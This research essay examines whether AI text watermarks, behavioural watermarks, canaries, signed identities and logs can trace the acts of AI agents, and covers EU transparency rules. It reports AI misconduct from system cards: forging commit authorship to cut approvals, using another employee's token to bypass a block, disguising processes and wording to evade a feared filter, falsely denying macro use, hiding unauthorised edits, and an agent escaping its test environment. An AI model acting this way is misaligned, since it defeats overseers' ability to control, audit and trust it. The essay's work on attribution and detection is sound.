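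Researchers can also use steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature and watching what the model does. Anthropic tried this on a transcript in which the model had searched a computer's memory for passwords and similar credentials. Strengthening and weakening a feature for unsafe and risky code both reduced the searching. The model more often refused the task as unsafe when the feature was strengthened, and worked by ordinary means without considering the search when it was weakened. A steering experiment on watermark removal could produce the same ambiguity, so researchers would have to read what the model did as well as count how often it removed the mark.

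### Five cases

The simplest case is a mark lost in routine editing, for example when a model that doesn't mark its output revises a document. The editing agent may have read that the text was marked, but if it would have made the same edits to unmarked text, the loss was a side effect.

False marks can also arise innocently. According to a FreeBSD forum thread, *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage*, Microsoft's code editor credited its AI assistant, Copilot, with changes people had made themselves. The false credit came from the product's default setting, not from a model's choice. The thread quotes a reply, apparently from one of the editor's developers, that agrees the editor should not credit AI for such changes and promises a fix.

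A user who asks for a rewrite may want clearer prose or may want to defeat a detector. If the user asks only for clarity, the model has no reason to consider the mark and would rewrite the text the same way without one. If the user asks it to remove a watermark and it complies, the model is aware of the mark and rewrites the text in order to remove it. The attempt is then deliberate by this test, although the purpose is the user's. An investigator therefore needs to establish both whether the model acted deliberately and whether anybody asked it to.

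Operators make the same kind of decision in advance, through a setting. Programmers save their work in commits, which record each change and its author, and propose changes to a shared project in pull requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*, Claude Code by default adds a line to each commit naming Claude as a co-author and a note to each pull request saying that Claude Code generated it. The operator can reword or hide either. Company administrators can impose settings that employees cannot override, so a firm could presumably make this choice for its whole staff. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, has a comparable setting. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) recommends keeping the byline because it gives auditors a record and lets a team require two human approvals for everything Codex writes.

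Anthropic seems to have used this option itself. In March 2026, it accidentally published some of Claude Code's internal source code and blamed human error in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). *Inside Claude Code* reports that the code contained an "undercover mode", in which the agent contributes to public projects without leaving a signature. According to the programmers' note at the top of an unofficial copy of the file, *source dump of claude code*, the mode removes all attribution so that the names of unreleased models and internal projects don't leak, and the model is not told which model it is. The mode switches on automatically unless the work is going to a listed internal project.

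Here the operator meets all three conditions, and the programmers' note records the reason. The model makes no choice if the program leaves the byline out, and if the prompt tells the model to leave it out, the model is following an instruction, as it does for a user. The missing byline is not evidence in either case that the model wanted to hide. Leaving it out also does not affect the token-level watermark.

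When researchers train a model to imitate a mark, they are again the ones making the deliberate choice. Nothing suggests that Gu and colleagues' student model represented the green-list pattern as anyone's mark, and it would presumably write the same way if no detector existed.

It is less obvious whether a model forges deliberately when training rewards it for passing a detector. Training then produces a pattern because it passes the detector, much as moths evolved their colouring because it fools birds, but the finished model may contain no information about detectors. By the test used here, a model without that information does not forge deliberately, and an investigator would do better to examine the people who set the reward.

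In the remaining case, an agent removes a mark for its own ends. Suppose an agent is told to write a report, and nobody mentions watermarks. It runs the finished text through a model that adds no watermark so that nobody can trace the report back to the agent, and it would have skipped this step if the other model had added the same mark. All three conditions hold, though a person reading only the log might take the step for a proofreading request.

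### The nearest documented incidents

The closest published example involves the author name on code commits. For its June 2026 system card on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model by its own staff. In one, a user wanted help merging a pull request that needed two human approvals because an agent had written the commits. The model had earlier saved a note to always name the user as the author, which would reduce the requirement to one approval. It prepared a copy of the commits under the user's name, but a permission check blocked the change. The model then dropped the plan and left that step to the user.

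The note connects authorship with the number of approvals, which clearly shows awareness. It also includes the benefit of the false byline, which is strong evidence of dependence. The block prevented the effect, so this was an attempted forgery. Anthropic does not explain what led the model to write the note, so a person may have suggested the rule. The model was trying to finish the user's task sooner, which is different from wanting to escape notice in general.

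In another incident, a false byline was only a side effect. During an automated test, Mythos 5 had to create a pull request, but the usual tool was blocked for security reasons. It found another employee's access token and used it, after noting in its reasoning that the request would appear under that person's name and that this was "ethically questionable". Going ahead anyway was serious misconduct, but Mythos 5 needed a token that worked and would probably have used one under any name.

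The same system card describes Mythos 5 agents that disguised the names of their programs. A faulty test set-up had started several agents in the same workspace, where they were supposed to solve mathematics problems but had to share files and computing limits. Many shut down the others' programs and tried to protect their own. Some gave new programs disguised names or started decoys. Some also adopted a "disguised vocabulary" because they wrongly believed that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and shutting them down. Anthropic observed this kind of conflict in one instance.

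The disguises were probably deliberate, since a program's name makes no difference to a mathematics problem. But any user of the computer can choose a program's name without involving a key or a sampler, and the agents were hiding from each other. The disguised vocabulary is a little closer to stripping a watermark, because the agents intended to change their wording to get past a detector. However, the detector they imagined looked for particular words, and it didn't exist.

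The April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview describes a false mark. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros (small programs that automate steps in an application) or scripts. It used macros anyway and added a line at the top of its code, with no function in the program, stating that it had not. The verbaliser described the line as a signal to possible checkers and a trick, while the model's written reasoning did not mention graders. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden awareness caused the model to add the line. One way to test this would have been to run the task again with a credible statement that nobody would inspect the code.

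The false line was about how the model had done the work and didn't identify the system that produced it. It contained no secret pattern, so anybody could have typed it. It shows that a model can add a false statement that seems aimed at a checker, which takes much less skill than forging a keyed watermark.

Earlier versions of Mythos Preview also removed traces. One found a way to edit files without permission and then kept its edits out of the project's change history. In what seems to be the same episode, the model wrote that its clean-up would keep later file comparisons tidy, but the verbaliser described the purpose as avoiding detection. Anthropic found cover-ups in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, and no clear case in the final version.

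A model can remove traces without trying to cover up what it did. When Mythos 5 lacked permission to edit some files during a test, it wrote a workaround that would delete itself after use. Going around the permissions was still wrong, but the model labelled the workaround clearly in the code and described it to the user in its final message.

### What the lack of a clear case means

None of these incidents shows a model removing or forging its own watermark without a request. It is uncertain whether anyone had publicly reported such a case by December 2026. These few incidents, nearly all published by one company, cannot rule one out.

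One possible reason there is no clear case is that models lack the necessary skill or motive. Lack of skill could explain the absence of forgery, which requires learning a keyed pattern. It hardly explains the absence of stripping, since an agent with access to an unmarked model can pass on that model's text.

Lack of motive better explains why a model would leave its watermark in place. Anthropic's review of Mythos 5's training found no clear sign of unexpected goals, and every clearly deceptive action was at least roughly aimed at completing the task. A watermark rarely gets in the way of a task. The byline did get in the way, because it meant waiting for a second approval, and the model then tried to change it. If websites began to reject marked text, or companies sent it for extra review, agents would have the same kind of reason to remove a watermark.

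The other explanation is that nobody has looked properly. Anthropic published both system cards before it announced its text watermark in August 2026, so the cards could hardly have covered attempts to remove it. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use might catch a model that wrote down a plan to remove a mark. But a model that asked another system to polish its prose, without mentioning the mark, would look like any other careful writer. To detect such an attempt, someone would have to compare detector scores before and after the edit, then vary the circumstances to find out whether the edit depended on the watermark.

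For now, a lack of testing seems the better explanation for why stripping hasn't been observed, while a lack of skill may be enough to explain why forgery hasn't. An experiment could test for a motive to strip the mark by giving an agent a task in which marked text needs a second approval, along with access to a rewriting service that produces unmarked text. If the agent used the service no more often than when marked text needed only one approval, that would be evidence against such a motive.

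## What marks can prove about the acts of AI agents

An investigator usually starts with the damage and has to work back to the agent. Suppose an AI agent emails a supplier a false complaint, then logs in to the supplier's website and cancels forty orders. The supplier has the email and a record of the requests to its website, but does not know whose agent sent them.

### The accountability argument

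Provenance markers could settle the matter if four premises held:

1. The act left a trace, and the trace carries a mark.
2. The mark is genuine, so the system it points to really produced the trace.
3. The mark identifies the party responsible for the act.
4. A missing mark is evidence that the system did not produce the trace.

A supplier can use a mark to blame somebody only if the trace carries the mark, the mark is genuine, and the mark can be linked to the responsible party. To clear a suspect because there is no mark, the supplier needs to show that a missing mark means the suspect did not leave the trace. Each of these premises can fail while the others hold.

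### Acts that leave no marked text

The email is prose, so it can carry a token-level watermark, but the cancellations almost certainly can't. To cancel an order, the model writes a tool name and an order number. Once it has decided which order to cancel, only one sequence of tokens will work, so the sampler has no choices in which to embed a watermark. Software then turns those tokens into a web request, and the supplier's server records only the request.

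*TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why token-level watermarks suit agents poorly. First, an agent's log keeps structured records of tool calls, their arguments and the results, but drops most of the words in which the model expressed its decisions. Second, few usable decisions remain. There are about 1.4 per task on ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that agents solve by calling online tools, and 23 to 25 on ALFWorld, a simulated household, while a text detector usually has hundreds of tokens. Third, many decisions allow only one sensible tool, and a watermark that pushed the agent toward another would make the agent fail.

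*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes "Alice bookmarked a post with the tag #TravelInspiration". The system records only two actions from this sentence, bookmarking and tagging, and discards the wording that could have held a watermark.

### What a result is worth after tampering

Whether a mark is genuine and what its absence means are matters of probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector flags 90 per cent of emails that a certain model wrote and 1 per cent of all others. Before testing, the supplier thinks the model is as likely as not to have written the email, so the example uses 200 emails, 100 from the model and 100 from elsewhere. The detector flags 90 of the model's emails and one of the others, so the chance that a flagged email came from the model is 90 in 91, or 98.9 per cent. It leaves 10 of the model's emails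 and 99 of the others unflagged, so the chance that an unflagged email came from the model is 10 in 109, or 9.2 per cent.

The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if the model wrote it) / P(result if it did not)

Next, suppose somebody strips the mark from 40 per cent of the model's emails, and the detector never flags a stripped one. The detector then finds 54 of the model's 100 emails, and the chance that an unflagged email came from the model rises to 46 in 145, or 31.7 per cent. If instead somebody forges the mark on 5 per cent of the 100 other emails, and the detector flags every forgery, it flags about six of the other emails instead of one. The chance that a flagged email came from the model falls to 93.8 per cent.

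| Invented conditions | Model wrote it, if flagged | Model wrote it, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| 40% of the model's text stripped | 98.2% | 31.7% |
| 5% of other text spoofed | 93.8% | 9.6% |
| Both | 90.1% | 32.8% |

Stripping barely affects what a positive result means, but makes a negative one much less informative. Spoofing has the opposite effect.

These averages understate how much spoofing would matter in a dispute, because a forger chooses emails that will cause trouble rather than picking them at random. If half of the disputed emails from elsewhere were forgeries, a positive result would mean only a 64 per cent chance that the model was the author. That chance also depends on the share of emails the model wrote. If it wrote just one in a hundred, the chance after a positive result would be 47.6 per cent without tampering, and 13.3 per cent if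 5 per cent of other text were spoofed.

Testing more documents may not help much, because an agent that strips one document may strip them all. Suppose the supplier has ten emails from the same sender and none is flagged. If nothing had been stripped, this would practically rule out the model. If each of the model's emails independently had a 40 per cent chance of being stripped, the chance that the model wrote them would still be only about 0.05 per cent. But if 40 per cent of the model's users strip everything and the rest strip nothing, the chance is 30.7 per cent, almost the same as for one email.

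Nobody has published real values for the shares of stripped and spoofed text. The experiments in earlier sections measured how often attempts succeed, not how often they are made. Marks can also be missing for innocent reasons. For example, according to the law firm Cobalt, EU rules do not require anyone to retroactively mark content that was in circulation before 2 August 2026.

*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) points out that forgery makes both framing and repudiation possible. An operator whose agent did write the complaint could repudiate it by claiming that a competitor had faked the mark.

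### From a model to an account

Even a mark known to be genuine may not identify anyone in particular. Anthropic's text watermark, for example, does not identify the user. If a million accounts used Claude on the day a text was generated, Anthropic could not tell from the watermark alone which of them produced it.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing step agent attribution, which means starting from something an agent did and finding the operator who deployed it. The necessary evidence often exists but is split between the affected service and the model vendor. The service can see the harmful actions and the network traffic, but not which vendor, session or account was behind them. The vendor has logs that link each model call to an account, but no efficient way to find the session that matches a complaint.

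Chocron and colleagues cite a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its evaluation. The attack was traced to its source only after the two investigations were connected.

Their solution is to place an identifying signal in what the agent reads instead of what it writes:

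1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive signal, called a canary, into something the agent will read. In the example, a reply to the email could contain a made-up reference code.
2. The authority notes when the agent read it.
3. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
4. The vendor searches the model inputs it logged in that window, and finds the session and account that received the canary. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the details on for investigation.

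An operator who wants to avoid this could have a program rewrite everything before the model sees it, which would destroy a reference code. Chocron and colleagues therefore use canaries based on meaning or style that the agent needs for its job, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. For messaging agents, they listed 30 writing patterns, and the authority secretly picks three, five or nine of them. Suppose it picks five, and the vendor counts three as a match. If the vendor's classifier made no mistakes, an operator who knew the list but not the selection would have to suppress 28 of the 30 patterns to be sure of avoiding a match. Suppressing 15 would work half the time. The more patterns the operator suppresses, the less useful information the agent receives.

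Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with exact codes when the operator does not try to evade them, and robust detection with the other kind when the operator does. The method also helps if the model itself is the problem, because the vendor can record the input before the model responds, so the model cannot strip the canary by changing how it writes.

The method requires an honest vendor that keeps logs, and it does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own computers. The authority also has to predict what the agent will read next. If the agent has already stopped but the vendor has kept the logs, an investigator might still search them for a long, distinctive passage that the agent is known to have read.

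Finding the account does not establish who is responsible, either. A malicious web page can redirect an agent that an operator set up for a legitimate purpose, in which case the account holder is also a victim. The agent may also have used someone else's credentials, as Mythos 5 did with another employee's access token.

### Marks in an agent's choices

A behavioural watermark is a keyed pattern in an agent's choice of actions rather than words. Because logs record actions, it can survive when a token-level watermark is lost.

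AgentMark marks an agent's choice of what to do next, such as which tool to use. At each step, the model lists possible moves with a probability for each. A separate program then chooses one, using a secret key and the next bits of an identifier. Suppose the model gives three tools probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The program first selects a group: the top tool alone with probability 0.2, the top two with probability 0.2, or all three with probability 0.6. Every tool in the selected group is equally likely, and the identifier's bits determine which one the agent uses. The top tool's overall probability is still 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the other two also keep their original probabilities. A choice like this carries slightly more than one bit of the identifier on average.

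Each hidden bit gives the verifier one equation about the whole identifier, so the verifier can recover it from any large enough set of surviving steps. This protects against gaps in the log, the threat Huang and colleagues focus on. But the verifier also needs the context and probabilities at each step, and changes to either can prevent recovery. Ji and colleagues note that in AgentMark's own test, paraphrasing what the agent had observed reduced bit recovery to 16.8 per cent. They attribute this to changes in the probabilities the model listed, because the test kept the keys fixed.

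TRACE addresses a more powerful opponent, a reseller who passes off a developer's agent as its own and can edit the log at will. It combines two marks. The selection mark determines which action the agent takes, using a keyed race like the one in Aaronson's method. The race is seeded from nearby log entries, so deleting an entry disrupts only the neighbouring choice. The tally mark determines how many records follow each decision by adding a harmless extra record at positions set by a second key, and rewording the log does not change this count.

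In Gao and colleagues' tests, agents with TRACE completed as many tasks as unmarked ones, while a green-list method applied to actions lowered the completion rate by up to 8.1 percentage points. The selection mark reached z-scores near 100 on long logs and remained detectable after 70 per cent of steps were deleted. The tally mark survived rewriting of any strength. Heavy deletion combined with rewriting could still defeat both marks, though Gao and colleagues argue that doing this would ruin a reseller's own service.

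Short tasks make marks hard to detect even without an opponent. Suppose every choice is between four equally likely tools, and the detector scores them as in Aaronson's method. A marked choice scores 2.08 on average, compared with 1 for an unmarked one, so reaching a z-score of 4 takes about 14 choices. At 1.4 choices per task, that is ten ToolBench tasks. A single harmful act would usually provide too little evidence to detect the mark.

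Ji and colleagues' scheme marks groups of similar actions instead of individual ones, so renaming a tool does not destroy the mark. A secret key and the group of the previous action determine which groups are green, and the program usually steers the agent toward a green one. The table compares this scheme with an earlier one that marks exact action names. It shows the share of marked batches, each containing the logs of 20 tasks, that the detector caught across five models at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

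| Condition | Exact actions | Groups of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered log | 100% | 71–84% |
| Actions reworded | 5–17% | 49–66% |
| 30% of steps deleted | 81–93% | 45–59% |
| Both | 3–8% | 21–34% |

Marking groups makes the scheme much better at surviving rewording, but worse at everything else. It also affects what the agent does, as marked agents made the same choice as unmarked ones only 72 to 83 per cent of the time.

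Ji and colleagues also tested forgery, which they say earlier work on behavioural watermarks had not studied. When the groups were public, an attacker who had seen some marked logs could choose new actions that passed every time. Hiding the grouping behind a key cut the pass rate to 21 per cent, or 1.2 per cent with a finer division. But the key offers little protection against copying. Sequences that followed the transitions between actions in genuine logs passed in 76 to 98 per cent of attempts, and Ji and colleagues leave this problem open.

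A behavioural watermark could in principle identify an account, but only after the agent has made many choices. Ji and colleagues calculate that a 128-bit identifier would need at least 422 steps. At the same rate, the 20 bits needed to distinguish a million accounts would take about 66 steps, or nearly fifty ToolBench tasks.

None of the three threat models includes an agent that tries to avoid its own mark. All three schemes use probabilities that the model itself supplies, and a model that always assigned nearly all the probability to one action would leave little room for a mark in its choices. The probabilities also depend on how they are requested. When Ji and colleagues asked for them in two different ways, the resulting entropies had a correlation of only 0.13. TRACE's tally mark should hold up better, because software outside the model adds the extra records. But TRACE also assumes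 that whoever edits the log cannot change what the agent did, and this assumption fails when the editor is the misbehaving agent itself.

### Signed identities and outside logs

An operator could instead give an agent a private key and have it sign every request. The supplier could check each signature with the matching public key. This would work even on a single cancellation, however little choice the request involved. The supplier would have to refuse unsigned requests, since an agent could otherwise leave the signature off. A signature shows only that someone used the key. If an agent can read its key, it can give the key to others, and if it finds another agent's key, it can act under that agent's name. Keeping the key in a separate program that signs requests for the agent would reduce both risks.

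Gao and colleagues add that signing a log proves only that nobody has changed a log one already trusts. A reseller who wants to hide an agent's origin can discard the developer's signature. The paper therefore presents behavioural watermarks as an addition to signed logs, useful when the party under suspicion holds the records.

A log kept outside the agent's reach avoids many of the difficulties of watermarks. If every action passes through a service that records it, and the agent has no permission to edit the record, the log works however predictable the action was and however the agent worded it. An earlier version of Mythos Preview kept its edits out of a project's change history, which shows why a log the agent can alter is not enough. Even an outside log does not contain actions the agent takes without going through the recording service.

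Who keeps the log also matters. An operator can alter its own records but not the vendor's, and the vendor may have its own reasons to hide what its model did. VOW's verifiable detection addresses this second problem for text.

| Evidence | Works for one web request? | What it points to | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level watermark | No | A developer's models | Anyone with an unmarked model to rewrite the text |
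| Behavioural watermark | No | An agent, or an account if it carries a number | Someone who can edit the log, and perhaps the agent |
| Signed identity | Yes | The holder of a key | Anyone who obtains the key |
| Vendor's log | Yes, if someone can match it to the request | An account | The vendor, or an operator who uses no vendor |

### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker attributes the extra time to the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments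 adopted in July, and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that an agent's output needs a mark if it is generated text, sound or imagery that people will perceive. Web requests, browser actions and the model's intermediate reasoning do not need one. Neither do source code, including comments integral to it, and messages between agents that no human sees. In the example, the provider would have to mark the complaint, but not the cancellations or a script the agent wrote to carry them out. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

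These exclusions make sense because the rule is meant to help people tell AI-generated content from other content. Tracing the acts of agents is a different task, and under the Guidelines providers need not keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed. Another provision of Article 50 comes closer to what the supplier needs. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the final Guidelines cover an obligation to disclose both that an agent is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. An honest disclosure would answer the supplier's question, but an agent could omit or falsify it as easily as any byline.

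Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026. Signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. They must also add signed metadata to text in a file that can hold it, such as a PDF. Because text watermarks are less reliable than other marks, signatories may for now restrict the text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need.

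The Code also allows providers to log their systems' outputs, but logging alone is not enough. The logs may contain only output data, users must have control over what the provider records, and the provider must delete the data once it has served its purpose. Bontcheva and colleagues state that this creates no general commitment to log prompts. These rules protect privacy, but they also mean the Code does not guarantee the input logs that Chocron and colleagues' method would search.

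The Guidelines require marks to withstand "common alterations and adversarial attacks". The Code's list of ordinary changes includes paraphrasing and repeated translation. Signatories must also assess their marks against malicious copying, removal, regeneration and modification, and measure whether the detector can identify tampering with a mark that is meant to misrepresent where the content came from. That last test would be demanding for text if providers took it seriously, because a standard detector cannot detect that someone has deleted a "not".

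But neither document sets a minimum detection rate, and both limit the duty to what is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. The European Commission says providers need not use technology that does not yet exist or is not yet on the market. So a provider presumably would not break the law just because a thorough rewrite removes its watermark.

The Code's measures for providers never describe the model itself as the one removing a mark. The closest is a promise that a signatory's system will not intentionally alter or remove existing metadata when it transforms content it is given. This would cover an agent that edits a signed picture, but the promise does not mention watermarks. A separate clause requires signatories' terms of use to prohibit deployers and other third parties from tampering with metadata. Signatories must also not sell or promote tools meant to circumvent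 marks.

However, the Code does not prevent a provider from considering its own model as a possible source of attacks. Signatories choose which attacks are plausible, given the type of content and how people use the system, and the Code encourages them to update that assessment often. A provider whose agents can call outside rewriting services could reasonably include those agents in its assessment.

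### The case for marking and the critics' reply

Despite these limits, supporters of marking can still point out that many harmful agents are not hiding. Chocron and colleagues describe a customer service agent that harasses people because guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations, and a price-monitoring agent that overloads another company's servers. Their operators intend no harm and have no reason to remove marks. A watermark in the first agent's messages could tell a recipient which vendor to contact. The second agent may write no prose at all, so a log would have to identify the vendor instead.

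Marks can save investigators a lot of work even when they provide only an incomplete lead. Chocron and colleagues believe that existing investigative methods are good enough for individual incidents, but that each case takes a separate inquiry across several organisations, and that agents will cause incidents faster than investigators can handle them. A text watermark could narrow the search to one vendor, and a canary or a log could then identify the account. Marks also make hiding harder, because removing one is an extra step that may show up in an outside log.

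Critics can reply that the average case is the wrong one to consider, because the people and agents most worth tracing are also the most likely to strip their marks. If 90 per cent of the harmful text from a model had been stripped of its marks, and the other invented figures were unchanged, a missing mark would lower the investigator's estimate of the chance that the model wrote the text only from 50 to 47.9 per cent. A forged mark could also lead the investigator to accuse the wrong party, as Gu and colleagues warned.

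The critics are right that the supplier should respond to a mark on the email by asking a vendor for its records, not by suing the vendor or a customer. But this is no reason to stop marking text, because a lead can be useful even if it would be weak evidence in court. The stronger objection is that marking might replace better records. In the example, the forty cancellations caused most of the damage, and even a perfect text watermark would provide no evidence about them.

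For the email, the value of a mark depends mainly on how often people or agents strip or forge marks on harmful text. Vendors are best placed to measure this. In confirmed incidents where their logs already show that their model wrote the text, they could run the detector on the copies victims received and publish how often the mark was still there.
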